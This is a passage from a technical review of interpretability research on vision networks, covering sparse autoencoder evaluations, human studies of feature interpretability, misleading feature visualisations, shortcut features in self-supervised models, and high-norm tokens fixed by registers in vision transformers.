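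*SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) trains a single dictionary for DINO and CLIP's image and text encoders. For each picture, it adds up the encoders' outputs for each feature and selects the K features with the highest totals, which are then used for every network. The resulting features agree on concepts with an overlap score of 0.80 out of 1, compared with 0.22 for an earlier joint method. Much of this agreement comes from forcing the same features to be active in every network. A more informative part of the training requires the feature values from one network to reconstruct the activations of another.

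### Good reconstructions, unclear features

In September 2026, Chiaburu and colleagues tested whether good reconstruction means that the features are easy to interpret. They trained basic, TopK and matching pursuit SAEs on patch activations from three networks, including DINOv2, and three image collections, for a total of 27 combinations. Matching pursuit picked a direction 100 times per patch, each time choosing the one closest to the part of the activation not yet explained.

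Their main measure was the autointerpretability score, which tests how well a description predicts a feature's activations:

1. A captioning model describes each square of a picture, using a grid of four by four.
2. A language model receives the captions and the feature's activations for five of the pictures that excite it most, and proposes a description such as "green vegetation".
3. The language model receives captions for ten other pictures, five that excite the feature and five random ones, and predicts its activation in every square.
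4. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

They also calculated the monosemanticity score from *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025). This score is meant to be high when the images that activate a feature are similar to each other. Pach, Karthik and colleagues based their evaluation on a large user study.

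| | Basic SAE | TopK | Matching pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features active per patch | 50% | 20% | 0.8% |
| Reconstruction (R²) | 0.93 to 0.99 | 0.90 to 0.99 | 0.89 to 0.99 |
| Autointerpretability | 0.15 to 0.35 | 0.02 to 0.16 | 0.28 to 0.43 |
| Monosemanticity | 0.003 to 0.106 | 0.002 to 0.058 | 0.0004 to 0.015 |

Reconstruction was above 0.9 in all but one of the combinations, but neither measure of interpretability reached 0.5 in any of them. The two measures also gave conflicting results. The combination with the highest monosemanticity, 0.106, had an autointerpretability of only 0.16. On pictures of birds, the SAE's features scored higher than DINOv2's own neurons on autointerpretability (0.35 against 0.28) but lower on monosemanticity (0.050 against 0.060).

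Part of this disagreement may come from the formula for monosemanticity. As Chiaburu and colleagues give it, the score adds up the similarities of all pairs of pictures, weighted by the feature's activations, and divides by the total number of pairs. Suppose a feature is fully active for ten identical pictures out of 1,000 and inactive for the rest. It has one clear meaning, but its score is (10 × 9) / (1,000 × 999), or 0.00009. A vague feature that is fully active for half the pictures, with an average similarity of 0.4, scores 0.10. The formula therefore gives rare features low scores, which may be why the sparsest SAEs did so badly.

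The SAEs' codes were also unusually dense. In the TopK version, about 2,460 of the 12,288 features were active for each patch, compared with eight of 32,000 in Fel and colleagues' SAE. Such codes hardly meet the hypothesis's sparsity condition, so the low scores don't show that well-trained SAEs are as hard to interpret. The sparsest version did best on autointerpretability, which suggests that sparsity helps.

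The autointerpretability score relies on captions, which lose visual detail, so a low score can result from the captioning model rather than the feature. Chiaburu and colleagues compared the language model's scores with people's, but they used answers from only 16 of the 21 people they recruited and tested only two features, "branches" and "water". Across 14 pictures, the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87, so the true agreement could be anywhere from very weak to strong.

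Their results do show that reconstruction can't stand in for a test of meaning. They are weaker evidence about how interpretable SAE features are.

### Comparing features with annotated concepts

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (June 2026), Klotz, Dantas and colleagues compare SAE features with labels that people had already attached to pictures, such as "striped belly" for a bird, without using language models. Since an SAE may split one concept among several features, they look for a small group of features that together cover the concept.

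The quality of a match is measured by its F₁ score, which is twice the number of correct detections divided by the total number of detections plus the number of pictures that show the concept. Suppose 100 pictures show a striped belly. One feature detects 60 of them, another detects a different 30, and neither has false alarms. Separately, the features score 0.75 and 0.46, but if a detection by either feature counts, the pair scores 0.95.

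A feature can still match a label by coincidence. If most birds with striped bellies sit on branches, a branch feature could match the "striped belly" label. Klotz and colleagues therefore made pairs of artificial pictures that differ in one attribute, such as a bird with a plain belly and the same bird with a striped one. The features matched to stripes should become active in the second picture, and those matched to a plain belly should become inactive.

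For SAEs trained on CLIP and DINOv2, larger dictionaries matched the labels better but tended to respond less reliably to the changed pictures. A larger dictionary has more features to choose from, probably including more that merely occur together with the labelled concept. Klotz and colleagues recommend medium-sized dictionaries. Of the measures they evaluated, only their own reliably distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones. Scores that can't make this distinction are poor evidence that an SAE has found anything. Their test covers only labelled concepts, so it provides little information about a feature like "Elsewhere".

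### Concepts that aren't directions

Some of these problems may arise because the linear representation hypothesis is only partly true. According to Chiaburu and colleagues, *Do sparse autoencoders capture concept manifolds?* (Bhalla et al., 2026) favours analysing concepts as manifolds, or curved surfaces, instead of single directions.

An SAE could split a curved concept into several separate features. Suppose a network encodes the way a car faces as a point on a circle, and the SAE has eight directions spaced 45 degrees apart, with one active at a time. When an activation lies halfway between two neighboring directions, the reconstruction misses 15% of its squared length. Doubling the number of directions reduces this to 4%. But it only cuts the circle into smaller pieces, such as "car facing left" and "car facing slightly left", and no feature shows that the pieces form a circle.

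The same example may explain why runs on the same network find different features. The eight directions would cover the circle equally well if they were all turned by 20 degrees, so a run could find either set.

Fel and colleagues found several signs that DINOv2 doesn't fit the hypothesis well. The directions in their dictionary overlapped more than random ones would, although under the hypothesis they should be nearly at right angles. Some formed nearly opposite pairs, such as one for white shirts and one for black shirts. Because the code can't contain negative numbers, the SAE needs two features for what may be a single scale in the network. The three position features also aren't sparse, since they are active everywhere.

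"Into the Rabbit Hull" proposes that a token is a sum of several mixtures. A patch showing a rabbit could be mostly "rabbit" in a mixture of animals, mostly "brown" in a mixture of colours and mostly "fluffy" in a mixture of textures. In this view, a concept is a bounded region around a typical example rather than an unbounded direction. This fits how attention works, since each head outputs a weighted average and the layer adds the heads' outputs.

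The difference matters for experiments that change a feature. If Fel and colleagues are right, pushing activations far enough along a "rabbit" direction takes them outside the region that real pictures produce, and the network's response there may be weak evidence of how it represents rabbits. In DINOv2, straight lines between two tokens quickly left the region of real tokens, while paths through neighbouring tokens stayed close to it. Curved surfaces would also produce this result, and Fel and colleagues describe their evidence as compatible with their proposal but not proof of it.

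Some researchers have made SAEs a lower priority. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. Walker and colleagues cite it as evidence that activation-based methods can be brittle in practice.

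## Testing whether people can say what a feature responds to

Automatic scores for a sparse autoencoder's features often disagree, and it's unclear which reflect people's understanding. A more direct test is to show people images that activate a feature and ask them to predict its response to a new image. Anyone who understands the feature should do better than chance.

### Photographs explain neurons better than computed images

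Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran this test on InceptionV1, the network with the neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and car fronts. Participants saw nine images that strongly excited a neuron and nine that it responded to least. These reference images were either photographs or images computed by feature visualisation. Participants then had to choose which of two new photographs excited the neuron more.

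| Reference images | Computed | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strongest and nine weakest (first experiment, 10 people) | 82% | 92% |
| Nine strongest and nine weakest (second experiment, 23 people) | 72% | 91% |
| One strongest image only (second experiment) | 64% | 73% |

Without reference images, people were right about half the time, as expected from guessing. They would score 82% if they knew the answer in 64% of cases and guessed in the rest, and 92% if they knew it in 84% of cases. Experts on neural networks did no better than lay people, and neurons that researchers had hand-picked as easy to interpret were only slightly easier than random ones.

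The test pictures were also photographs, so the comparison may seem unfair to computed images. Borowski and colleagues reply that an explanation is meant to show how a neuron responds to real pictures. This is reasonable, and it suggests that the top photographs of the 2012 face neuron are more informative than the computed image of a face. But the test pictures were the most extreme ones available, so the scores are closer to an upper limit than to a typical result.

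### How feature visualisation can mislead

Computed images can also be completely wrong. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, altered a network so that its feature visualisations no longer had anything to do with its response to photographs. Suppose neuron F responds to feathers and neuron D to donuts. The researchers added a small classifier E, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a computed image, and three more neurons. Their wiring amounts to

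B = ReLU(D − kE)

C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

where k is a large constant, such as 100.

| Input | D | F | E | B | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of feathers | 1 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Photograph of a donut | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Computed image that resembles a donut | 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

In photographs, A responds to feathers. But feature visualisation starts from random noise, which E doesn't classify as a photograph, so the search maximises D's response and produces an image of a donut. Geirhos and colleagues manipulated every neuron in InceptionV1's last layer this way, and could make the neurons' visualisations show the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

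Such a circuit is unlikely to arise by accident, but a second trick exploits the fact that, in ordinary networks, computed images usually excite a neuron much more than any photograph does. The researchers added a term that stays at zero until the activation exceeds the range photographs produce. This made the computed images for all 512 neurons in one layer of a ResNet-50 nearly identical, without changing the network's accuracy.

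They also tested an unaltered InceptionV1. For each class, they computed an image to excite its output neuron and compared the activations it caused in every layer with those caused by photographs. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The computed images scored close to 0 through about the first two thirds of the network and higher after that. Some difference in the early layers is harmless, since a computed cat can have strange colours and textures. A mismatch that continues into the middle layers is more worrying, because it suggests that the image excites the output neuron by a different path through the network than photographs of real cats do.

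Geirhos and colleagues also proved that the images with the highest and lowest activations don't determine how a neuron responds to other images. For example, two neurons could both output 1 for the same cat face and 0 for the same blank wall, while one outputs 0.9 for dogs and the other 0.1. Without strong assumptions about the network, no one can guarantee a better prediction than the midpoint, 0.5, for other images. This is a worst case, and people in Borowski and colleagues' experiments did beat chance. Still, the proof supports Geirhos and colleagues' advice to use feature visualisation to suggest hypotheses but not to confirm them.

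Newer methods produce clearer images, but not necessarily more accurate ones. In a small study in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), four people and two AI models rated images of 100 SAE features without knowing which method had made them. All six gave their highest ratings to a method called EnergyDPS. They judged how clear the images' shared meaning was, not whether it predicted the feature's response to photographs, so a clear but misleading image could have scored well.

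### Groups that networks find without labels

In *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning*, Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020) tested whether people could understand groups of pictures found by networks that, unlike InceptionV1, were trained without labels. One network, SeLa, sorts pictures into clusters as it trains. The other was trained with MoCo, a contrastive method, and the researchers clustered its representations afterwards. Each method produced 3,000 clusters of ImageNet pictures.

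Participants saw ten random pictures from a cluster and chose which of two new pictures belonged to it. When the wrong picture was picked at random from outside the cluster, people were right 94% to 100% of the time for all but the most mixed clusters. They scored 99% on ImageNet's own classes. Many clusters that people understood well did not match any single ImageNet class, so a group can make sense to people even if the dataset has no label for it.

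When the wrong picture came from the most similar cluster, accuracy fell to between 55% and 75%. People had grasped a cluster's general theme but often not its boundary. There are three times as many clusters as ImageNet classes, so many boundaries fall within a class. Some of these divisions are easy to see, such as those between indoor and beach volleyball or between portraits and full-body pictures of snow leopards, but the low scores mean that many others are hard to see.

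Laina and colleagues then replaced the ten pictures with a short description written by a person. People told matching pictures from random ones with 78% to 99% accuracy. For SeLa's most mixed clusters, accuracy was 84% with the description and 72% with the ten pictures. Many of these clusters consisted of blurry or grainy pictures, and "low quality photo" conveys that faster than ten photographs of different things.

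These results show that training without labels can produce image clusters that people understand. They are weaker evidence that people can understand single neurons or directions, because a cluster depends on the whole representation.

### Larger networks are no easier to interpret

Larger networks might be easier to interpret because they have more room to give each feature its own neuron. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) checked this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* by running Borowski and colleagues' test on 767 neurons from nine networks. They collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed all quality checks. The networks had between 7 and 89 million parameters, and their training sets ranged from about a million labelled pictures to 400 million captioned ones.

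With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. They did no better on any other network than on InceptionV1, the oldest and smallest, and they did slightly worse on the newest designs. The study included CLIP networks but no networks trained on images alone.

People understood the neurons less well than the 80% accuracy suggests. For two of the networks, the researchers replaced the most extreme test pictures with ones from the 99th percentile of activations. Accuracy fell sharply when the reference images were photographs, and almost to chance when they were computed images. A picture at the 99th percentile still excites the neuron more than 99% of pictures do, so what people learned from the strongest examples didn't carry over well even to other strong ones.

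Testing all 7,000 or so neurons in InceptionV1 this way would cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program that compares each test picture with the reference pictures, using a similarity measure trained on human judgements. The program's scores correlated with people's at 0.98 when averaged over each network and at 0.80 for individual neurons, where noise in the human scores limits the correlation to about 0.82. The program also predicted which untested neurons people would find easiest and hardest, and tests with 236 new participants confirmed its predictions.

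The researchers then applied the program to more than 70 million neurons in 835 networks. More accurate networks tended to have less interpretable neurons. All 835 had at least some training on ImageNet's labels, so this result doesn't show how networks trained entirely without labels compare. The program also reproduces any flaw in the test it imitates.

### Choosing the right picture by elimination

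Colin and colleagues found such a flaw in 2026. Participants can sometimes choose correctly without knowing what a neuron responds to. For example, if the nine weakest reference images all show corn and one of the test pictures does too, the other picture is probably the right answer.

To measure this effect, the researchers kept the weakest reference images but replaced the strongest with ones from the middle of the neuron's range, which carry almost no information about what excites it. If the test measured only how well people understood what excites the neuron, they should have scored 50%. Instead, they were right 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32.

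In the 2023 study, the ResNet scored 83% and the transformer 80%. Colin and colleagues subtract the new baselines, which reverses the order, because the transformer is about 26 points above its baseline and the ResNet only 23. Another possible correction assumes that people either understand a neuron or fall back on elimination. Under that assumption, they understood the ResNet's neurons in (83 − 60) / (100 − 60) = 57.5% of cases and the transformer's in 56.9%. The reversal therefore depends on the correction, but in either case the ResNet's three-point lead is no evidence that its neurons are easier to understand.

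Elimination doesn't invalidate all the earlier results. Borowski and colleagues found that photographs helped people more than computed images did, even when they saw only one strong image and no weak ones. Laina and colleagues didn't show any examples from outside the cluster either.

### Clicking on a feature and describing it

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two pictures with two new tasks. They compared six vision transformers: ViT-S and ViT-B, which were trained on labels; DINOv2 and DINOv3; and CLIP and SigLIP, which learned from captioned images. ViT-S is smaller than the other five, which are about the same size.

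*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) found, using convolutional networks, that neurons with several meanings can hide differences between networks. The new study therefore tested features from sparse autoencoders rather than neurons. The researchers chose 559 ImageNet pictures covering different kinds of object. For each picture and network, they selected the three features that contributed most to a linear classifier's prediction, leaving out features active on more than 10% of patches. This gave 545 to 1,305 different features per network.

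For each feature, participants saw a computed image, the nine photographs that activated it most, and heatmaps showing which parts of those photographs mattered. In the first task, they clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to appear. In the second, they described the feature in a short sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. After excluding people who failed quality checks, the researchers analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 participants.

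A hidden heatmap of the new photograph determined the score for a click. If p is the share of pixels that are no hotter than the clicked one, and m is the same share for the heatmap's average value, the score is

0.5 × p/m, if p is below m

0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m)/(1 − m), otherwise

A click at the average value therefore scores 0.5, and a click on the hottest pixel scores 1. The following examples compare a feature whose heat is concentrated in a small area (m = 0.8) with one whose heat is spread out (m = 0.5).

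| Share of pixels no hotter than the click | Score, concentrated heat | Score, spread-out heat |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Colin and colleagues call 0.5 the chance level, but this is only approximate. Random clicks would average 0.50 for the spread-out feature and 0.35 for the concentrated one. Because the formula gives concentrated features lower scores by chance, it does not explain why they did better in the experiment.

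The researchers scored the descriptions in two ways. Plausibility is the similarity, according to CLIP, between a description and the relevant parts of the nine photographs, where chance is 0.19. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature. The table gives each network's median localizability (the click score times 100), plausibility and agreement. It also includes localizability recalculated with heatmaps from a second method, HSIC.

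| Network | Learned from | Localizability | With HSIC heatmaps | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labels | 86.0 | 73.8 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | Labels | 80.3 | 69.2 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | Captions | 79.7 | 72.2 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 72.4 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Captions | 71.4 | 57.8 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
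| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 64.9 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

ViT-B did better on all three measures of interpretability than the four networks of the same size trained without class labels. People felt most confident about DINOv2's features, but they were worst at locating those features and agreed least about what they were. The differences in confidence are small, but they show that a feature can seem clear to people who have misunderstood it.

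Even a correct name may not be enough to predict a feature's activations. Most participants in the survey by Chiaburu and colleagues named the "branches" and "water" features correctly. But when they predicted how strongly each feature would respond in different parts of new pictures, their predictions had an average correlation with the real activations of only 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water. A language model that received only captions reached 0.66 for branches and 0.88 for water.

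### What predicted interpretability

Colin and colleagues found that networks whose features depended on small regions of a picture were easier to interpret. They measured this property, which they call locality, with the formula

H = (√n − S/R) / (√n − 1)

where n is the number of pixels in the heatmap, S is the sum of their values and R is the square root of the sum of their squares. With four pixels, H is 1 if all the heat is in one pixel, 0.59 if two pixels share it equally, and 0 if all four do. Across the six networks, the correlation between average locality and interpretability was 0.91 for localizability, 0.99 for plausibility and 0.82 for agreement.

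This makes sense because it is easier to point at or name a small region, such as an ear, than to work out what matters to a feature that depends on half the picture. But the first correlation is partly a result of the experiment's design, since the same kind of heatmap determined both locality and the click score. The agreement between descriptions is more independent evidence, although the people who wrote them also saw heatmaps.

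The other predictor was how well a network agreed with people about broad categories, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or grass. On THINGS, a collection of human similarity judgements, the correlation with interpretability was about 0.85 for all three measures. A second collection gave correlations of 0.6 to 0.7, which were not statistically significant. Agreement about fine distinctions, such as those between butterfly species, did not predict interpretability. Neither did whether a network relied on the same parts of a picture as people do.

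Colin and colleagues also reported no statistically significant correlation between interpretability and performance on other tasks. The correlations were −0.48 to −0.60 for ImageNet classification, −0.54 to −0.77 for labelling the regions of a scene, and close to zero for telling which patches belong to the same object. With only six networks, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.8 to be significant, so the data don't rule out a moderate trade-off between performance and interpretability. The program's results for 835 networks suggest there is one, at least for single neurons.

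Six networks are also too few to separate the two positive predictors. The researchers tried many predictors, so one or two may have reached significance by chance. DINOv3 fits the locality explanation, because its training keeps patch features tied to their own part of the picture, and it scored almost nine points higher than DINOv2 on localizability. But it also trained on many more images. Only an experiment that changed the objective alone could show which difference mattered.

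### Whether labels make features easier to interpret

The comparison between ViT-B and DINOv3 depends heavily on the method used to make the heatmaps. ViT-B leads in localizability by 6.4 points with the original method but only 1.4 with HSIC. With HSIC, the smaller label-trained network also falls below both DINOv3 and CLIP. ViT-B's lead over DINOv2 is more robust, at 15 points with the original method and 8.9 with HSIC.

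Heatmaps are an imperfect standard for checking people's answers. The original method, RISE, covers random parts of a picture and records how the feature's activation changes. This identifies the parts the activation depends on, which aren't always the patches where the feature is active, as with DINOv2's "Elsewhere" features.

People may also tend to click on the main object whatever the feature is. This would raise the scores of networks whose most important features lie on that object, possibly including those trained to name it. Colin and colleagues don't report repeating their control experiment, which used uninformative reference pictures, for the clicking task. Doing so would show how much of each network's score comes from this habit.

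The choice of features may also have favoured the label-trained networks. The researchers trained the sparse autoencoders on activations from ImageNet pictures and selected the features that mattered most for predicting ImageNet's classes. DINOv2 and DINOv3 may have clearer features for other purposes, such as estimating depth. All the features came from the end of each network, so the results may not hold for earlier layers.

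The autoencoders are a less likely explanation for the gap. They reconstructed 71% to 90% of the variance in the activations, and ViT-B's reconstruction was among the worst. Depending on the network, 50% to 84% of features had a close match in a second autoencoder trained from a different random start. Counting only these stable features changed localizability by at most 3.3 points, and both label-trained networks stayed ahead.

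Even if the gap is real, the absence of labels may not be its cause. CLIP and SigLIP learned from captions written by people, and they also scored below ViT-B. CLIP did about as well as DINOv3, and SigLIP about as well as DINOv2, so captions made no consistent difference. Colin and colleagues conclude that the cause is the general style of training that all four networks share. But captions are not class labels, and none of the four networks was trained on a fixed set of categories. They also differ from ViT-B in their training images and objectives, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of labels.

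Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026), in *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, also found self-supervised and foundation models less interpretable than label-trained ones. That study comes from the same group and uses a similar clicking task, so it could share the same biases. Bau and colleagues found a similar pattern in an older comparison of AlexNets, but they counted matches with annotated concepts instead of testing people. Label-trained networks therefore probably have features that are somewhat easier for people to recognise. To find out whether the labels are responsible, researchers would need to train the same architecture on the same pictures with and without labels, then test both versions on people.

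## Learned features that designers discovered only afterwards

Tests with people start from features that researchers have already picked out. Researchers have found other features by accident, often because a network failed at a task it should have been good at or its attention maps looked strange.

Some of these features are shortcuts, which produce right answers for reasons that have little to do with the task. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in early 20th-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic. According to *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was responding to small changes in his handler's expression and posture. The effect was well known in networks trained with labels, and in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) looked for it in networks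 trained without labels. Nature Machine Intelligence later published the study, but the figures below come from the 2024 preprint.

### Tracing a similarity score back to pixels

A network trained without labels has no "cat" output to explain, so Kauffmann and colleagues explained the similarity between two pictures instead. They measured it as the dot product of the two representations:

y = Φ(x)·Φ(x′)

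The BiLRP method extends layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides a neuron's output among the parts of a picture. LRP works backwards through the layers, splitting each neuron's score among the neurons that feed into it in proportion to their contributions. If two inputs contributed 6 and 2, they get three quarters and one quarter of the score.

BiLRP does this for every neuron k in the representation of both pictures and combines the results:

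BiLRP(y) = Σₖ LRP(Φₖ(x)) ⊗ LRP(Φₖ(x′))

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every score in one picture by every score in the other. Suppose two X-rays each have two regions, printed text and lungs, and the representation has two neurons.

| Region | Share of neuron 1 | Share of neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray A, text | 3 | 0 |
| X-ray A, lungs | 1 | 1 |
| X-ray B, text | 3 | 0 |
| X-ray B, lungs | 0 | 2 |

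The representations are (4, 1) and (3, 2), so their similarity is 4 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 14. Pairing A's text with B's text contributes 3 × 3 + 0 × 0 = 9, while pairing A's lungs with B's lungs contributes only 1 × 0 + 1 × 2 = 2. The remaining 3 comes from pairing A's lungs with B's text.

BiLRP needs no labels and no prior guess about the shortcut, but a person still has to decide whether the highlighted regions are relevant. Splitting scores in proportion is also a convention and doesn't measure what would happen if a region changed. Kauffmann and colleagues therefore also tested the shortcuts by changing the test data.

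### Printed text in chest X-rays

The researchers first examined PubMedCLIP, a model for medical images. Its developers started from CLIP and trained it further on radiology images with captions, so it did not learn from images alone. For pairs of X-rays from COVID patients, BiLRP traced the similarity to printed annotations that appeared in both. This is an understandable result of the training, because text in an image often helps to match it with a caption. *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, an article from the researchers' institute, BIFOLD, traces PubMedCLIP's sensitivity to text back to CLIP.

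The researchers then trained a linear classifier on PubMedCLIP's representation to detect COVID. They combined two collections to imitate the early pandemic, when data were scarce. All the positive X-rays came from a varied collection on GitHub, and 94% of the negative ones used for training came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on positive and negative X-rays, was 88.6%. The published rates imply the following counts for the 140 test X-rays.

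| Test pictures | Number | Classified as COVID |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, from GitHub | 70 | 64 |
| Negative, from GitHub | 25 | 10 |
| Negative, from NIH | 45 | 0 |

The false positive rate was 14% overall, but 40% for pictures from GitHub and zero for those from NIH. Only 25 of the GitHub pictures were negative, so the true rate there could be between about 20% and 60%, but chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between the two sources.

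A program that answered "COVID" for every GitHub picture and "no" for every NIH picture would have had a balanced accuracy of 82.1% on this test, so the overall score of 88.6% is much less impressive than it looks. This also suggests that the labelled data were a large part of the problem, since any representation that encodes a picture's source would have allowed the same shortcut. The preprint gives no result for a label-trained network on this task, so the experiment doesn't show that training without labels made the problem worse.

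### People holding fish

SimCLR and Barlow Twins are clearer examples because they learn from images alone. Like SimCLR, Barlow Twins matches crops of the same picture, and the two differ mainly in how they prevent collapse. Kauffmann and colleagues trained linear classifiers on each network's representations to distinguish 16 kinds of fish in ImageNet. Photographs of some kinds, such as coho salmon, often show a person holding the fish. BiLRP traced the similarity between such photographs to the person's body and hardly at all to the fish.

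The researchers attribute this to cropping. A person in the middle of a photograph appears in most crops, so features for people are enough to match crops of the same photograph. The loss does not favor features for the fish over features for the person holding it. Features for people are useful for many other tasks and become a shortcut only when someone builds a fish classifier on top of them.

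A person in the picture is a useful clue to the kind of fish as long as some kinds appear with people more often than others. To weaken this clue, the researchers kept only pictures with people and reweighted them so that the most common kinds of fish no longer dominated.

| Network | All fish pictures | With people | Without people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 82.2% | 78.6% | 78.4% |
| Barlow Twins | 83.1% | 75.6% | 81.1% |
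| CLIP | 86.5% | 83.8% | 82.5% |
| Trained with labels | 86.2% | 84.2% | 81.9% |

The evidence is stronger for Barlow Twins than for SimCLR. Barlow Twins did 5.5 points worse on pictures with people than on those without, while the label-trained network did 2.3 points better. SimCLR's accuracy was about the same on both groups, so its drop from 82.2% may partly reflect the different mix of fish.

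The kinds of mistakes both networks made support the researchers' explanation. On pictures with people, more than 70% of their errors were confusions with one of the six kinds of fish that most often appear with people, compared with 55% for the label-trained network.

### Removing a shortcut

Kauffmann and colleagues tried to repair a similar fault in CLIP. Some of ImageNet's garbage truck pictures have a text logo in the lower left corner, and CLIP's representation encodes it strongly. When they added such a logo to every truck picture, the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. In more than half of its errors, the classifier labeled another kind of truck as a garbage truck.

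They then removed the filters that responded most strongly to text from an early layer of CLIP.

| Filters removed | Accuracy on original pictures | Accuracy with logos |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| 1 | 85.0% | 83.8% |
| 5 | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| 10 | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| 20 | 81.2% | 81.2% |

Removing five filters eliminated nearly all the damage, but removing 20 made the classifier worse on the original pictures. Repairing CLIP itself benefits every classifier built on it, but would probably hurt tasks that depend on reading text, such as recognising road signs.

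The researchers report no such repair for the X-ray or fish classifiers. The fish classifier would be harder to repair, because removing its features for people wouldn't add the missing features for fish.

Blurring the input fixed another shortcut, in systems that learn from pictures of good products and flag anything unusual as a defect. Two of these systems relied partly on fine noise in the photographs, and they did worse when the researchers switched to a better method of shrinking the images, which removed that noise. The F₁ score of PatchCore, which compares patch features from a pretrained network, fell from 0.92 to 0.85. A simpler system that compares pixels missed 26% of defects, up from 4%. When the pictures were blurred in both training and testing, PatchCore scored 0.96 even with the better shrinking method.

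### Background patches that encode the whole picture

DINOv2's developers discovered a different kind of unexpected feature, isolated bright spots in the network's attention maps, often on plain background (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, 2023). They were investigating why LOST, an algorithm that finds objects using a network's patch features, worked poorly with DINOv2. LOST had worked well with the original DINO, and DINOv2 was good at other tasks that require precise locations.

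The spots belonged to tokens with an unusually large norm, the length of a token's activation vector. Most patch tokens had a norm below 100, but 2.37% had one above 150. These high-norm tokens appeared only in the three largest of six model sizes, and only after a third of the training. They tended to occur where a patch looked much like its neighbours, as in a clear sky.

Darcet and colleagues trained linear probes on single tokens to find out what they encoded.

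| What the probe predicts | Ordinary patch token | High-norm patch token | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patch's position | 41.7% | 22.8% | – |
| ImageNet class | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
| Type of aircraft | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| Type of car | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |

A high-norm token therefore holds less information about its own patch than other tokens do, but often far more about the whole picture. A patch of plain sky can't show the type of aircraft, so attention must have brought that information from other patches. The researchers hypothesize that large networks learn to use the tokens of redundant patches to store and process information about the whole picture.

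The fix was to add registers, extra tokens that belong to no patch. The model can use them for the same purpose as the high-norm patches, and they are discarded at the end. With four registers, the high-norm patches disappeared, and computation rose by less than 2%. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 84.3% to 84.8%. On one collection, LOST correctly located an object in 55.4% of pictures, up from 35.3% but still below the 61.9% reached with the original DINO. With OpenCLIP, LOST did slightly worse after the same change.

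### What registers do

Later work confirmed the main observations but made the explanation less certain. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues repeated the experiments in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026). In the largest DINOv2 model, a probe on one high-norm token identified the ImageNet class for 68.3% of pictures, compared with 50.0% for an ordinary token. But high-norm tokens also occurred in some small networks, so size alone doesn't explain them. The second-largest DINOv2 model, which has less than a third as many parameters as the largest, had bright spots in its attention maps, but the tokens at those spots didn't have unusual norms. Baxevanakis and colleagues consider the underlying cause an open question.

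Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, identified part of the mechanism that produces high-norm tokens. In one OpenCLIP network, fewer than ten neurons in one layer were consistently very active just before the high norms appeared. When the researchers copied each of these neurons' highest activation to a token they chose and set the neuron's activation to zero at all other tokens, the high norm moved to the chosen token. They could also arrange several high-norm tokens in the shape of a heart. This is strong evidence that the neurons determine where high-norm tokens appear.

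Jiang and colleagues also used the neurons to move the high norms into an extra, untrained token. This improved DINOv2's region labelling as much as trained registers did, without any retraining. When they switched the neurons off instead, OpenCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet fell by about 20%, so the network needs high-norm tokens somewhere. *Vision Transformers with Self-Distilled Registers* describes another way to add registers to an existing network without retraining it from scratch.

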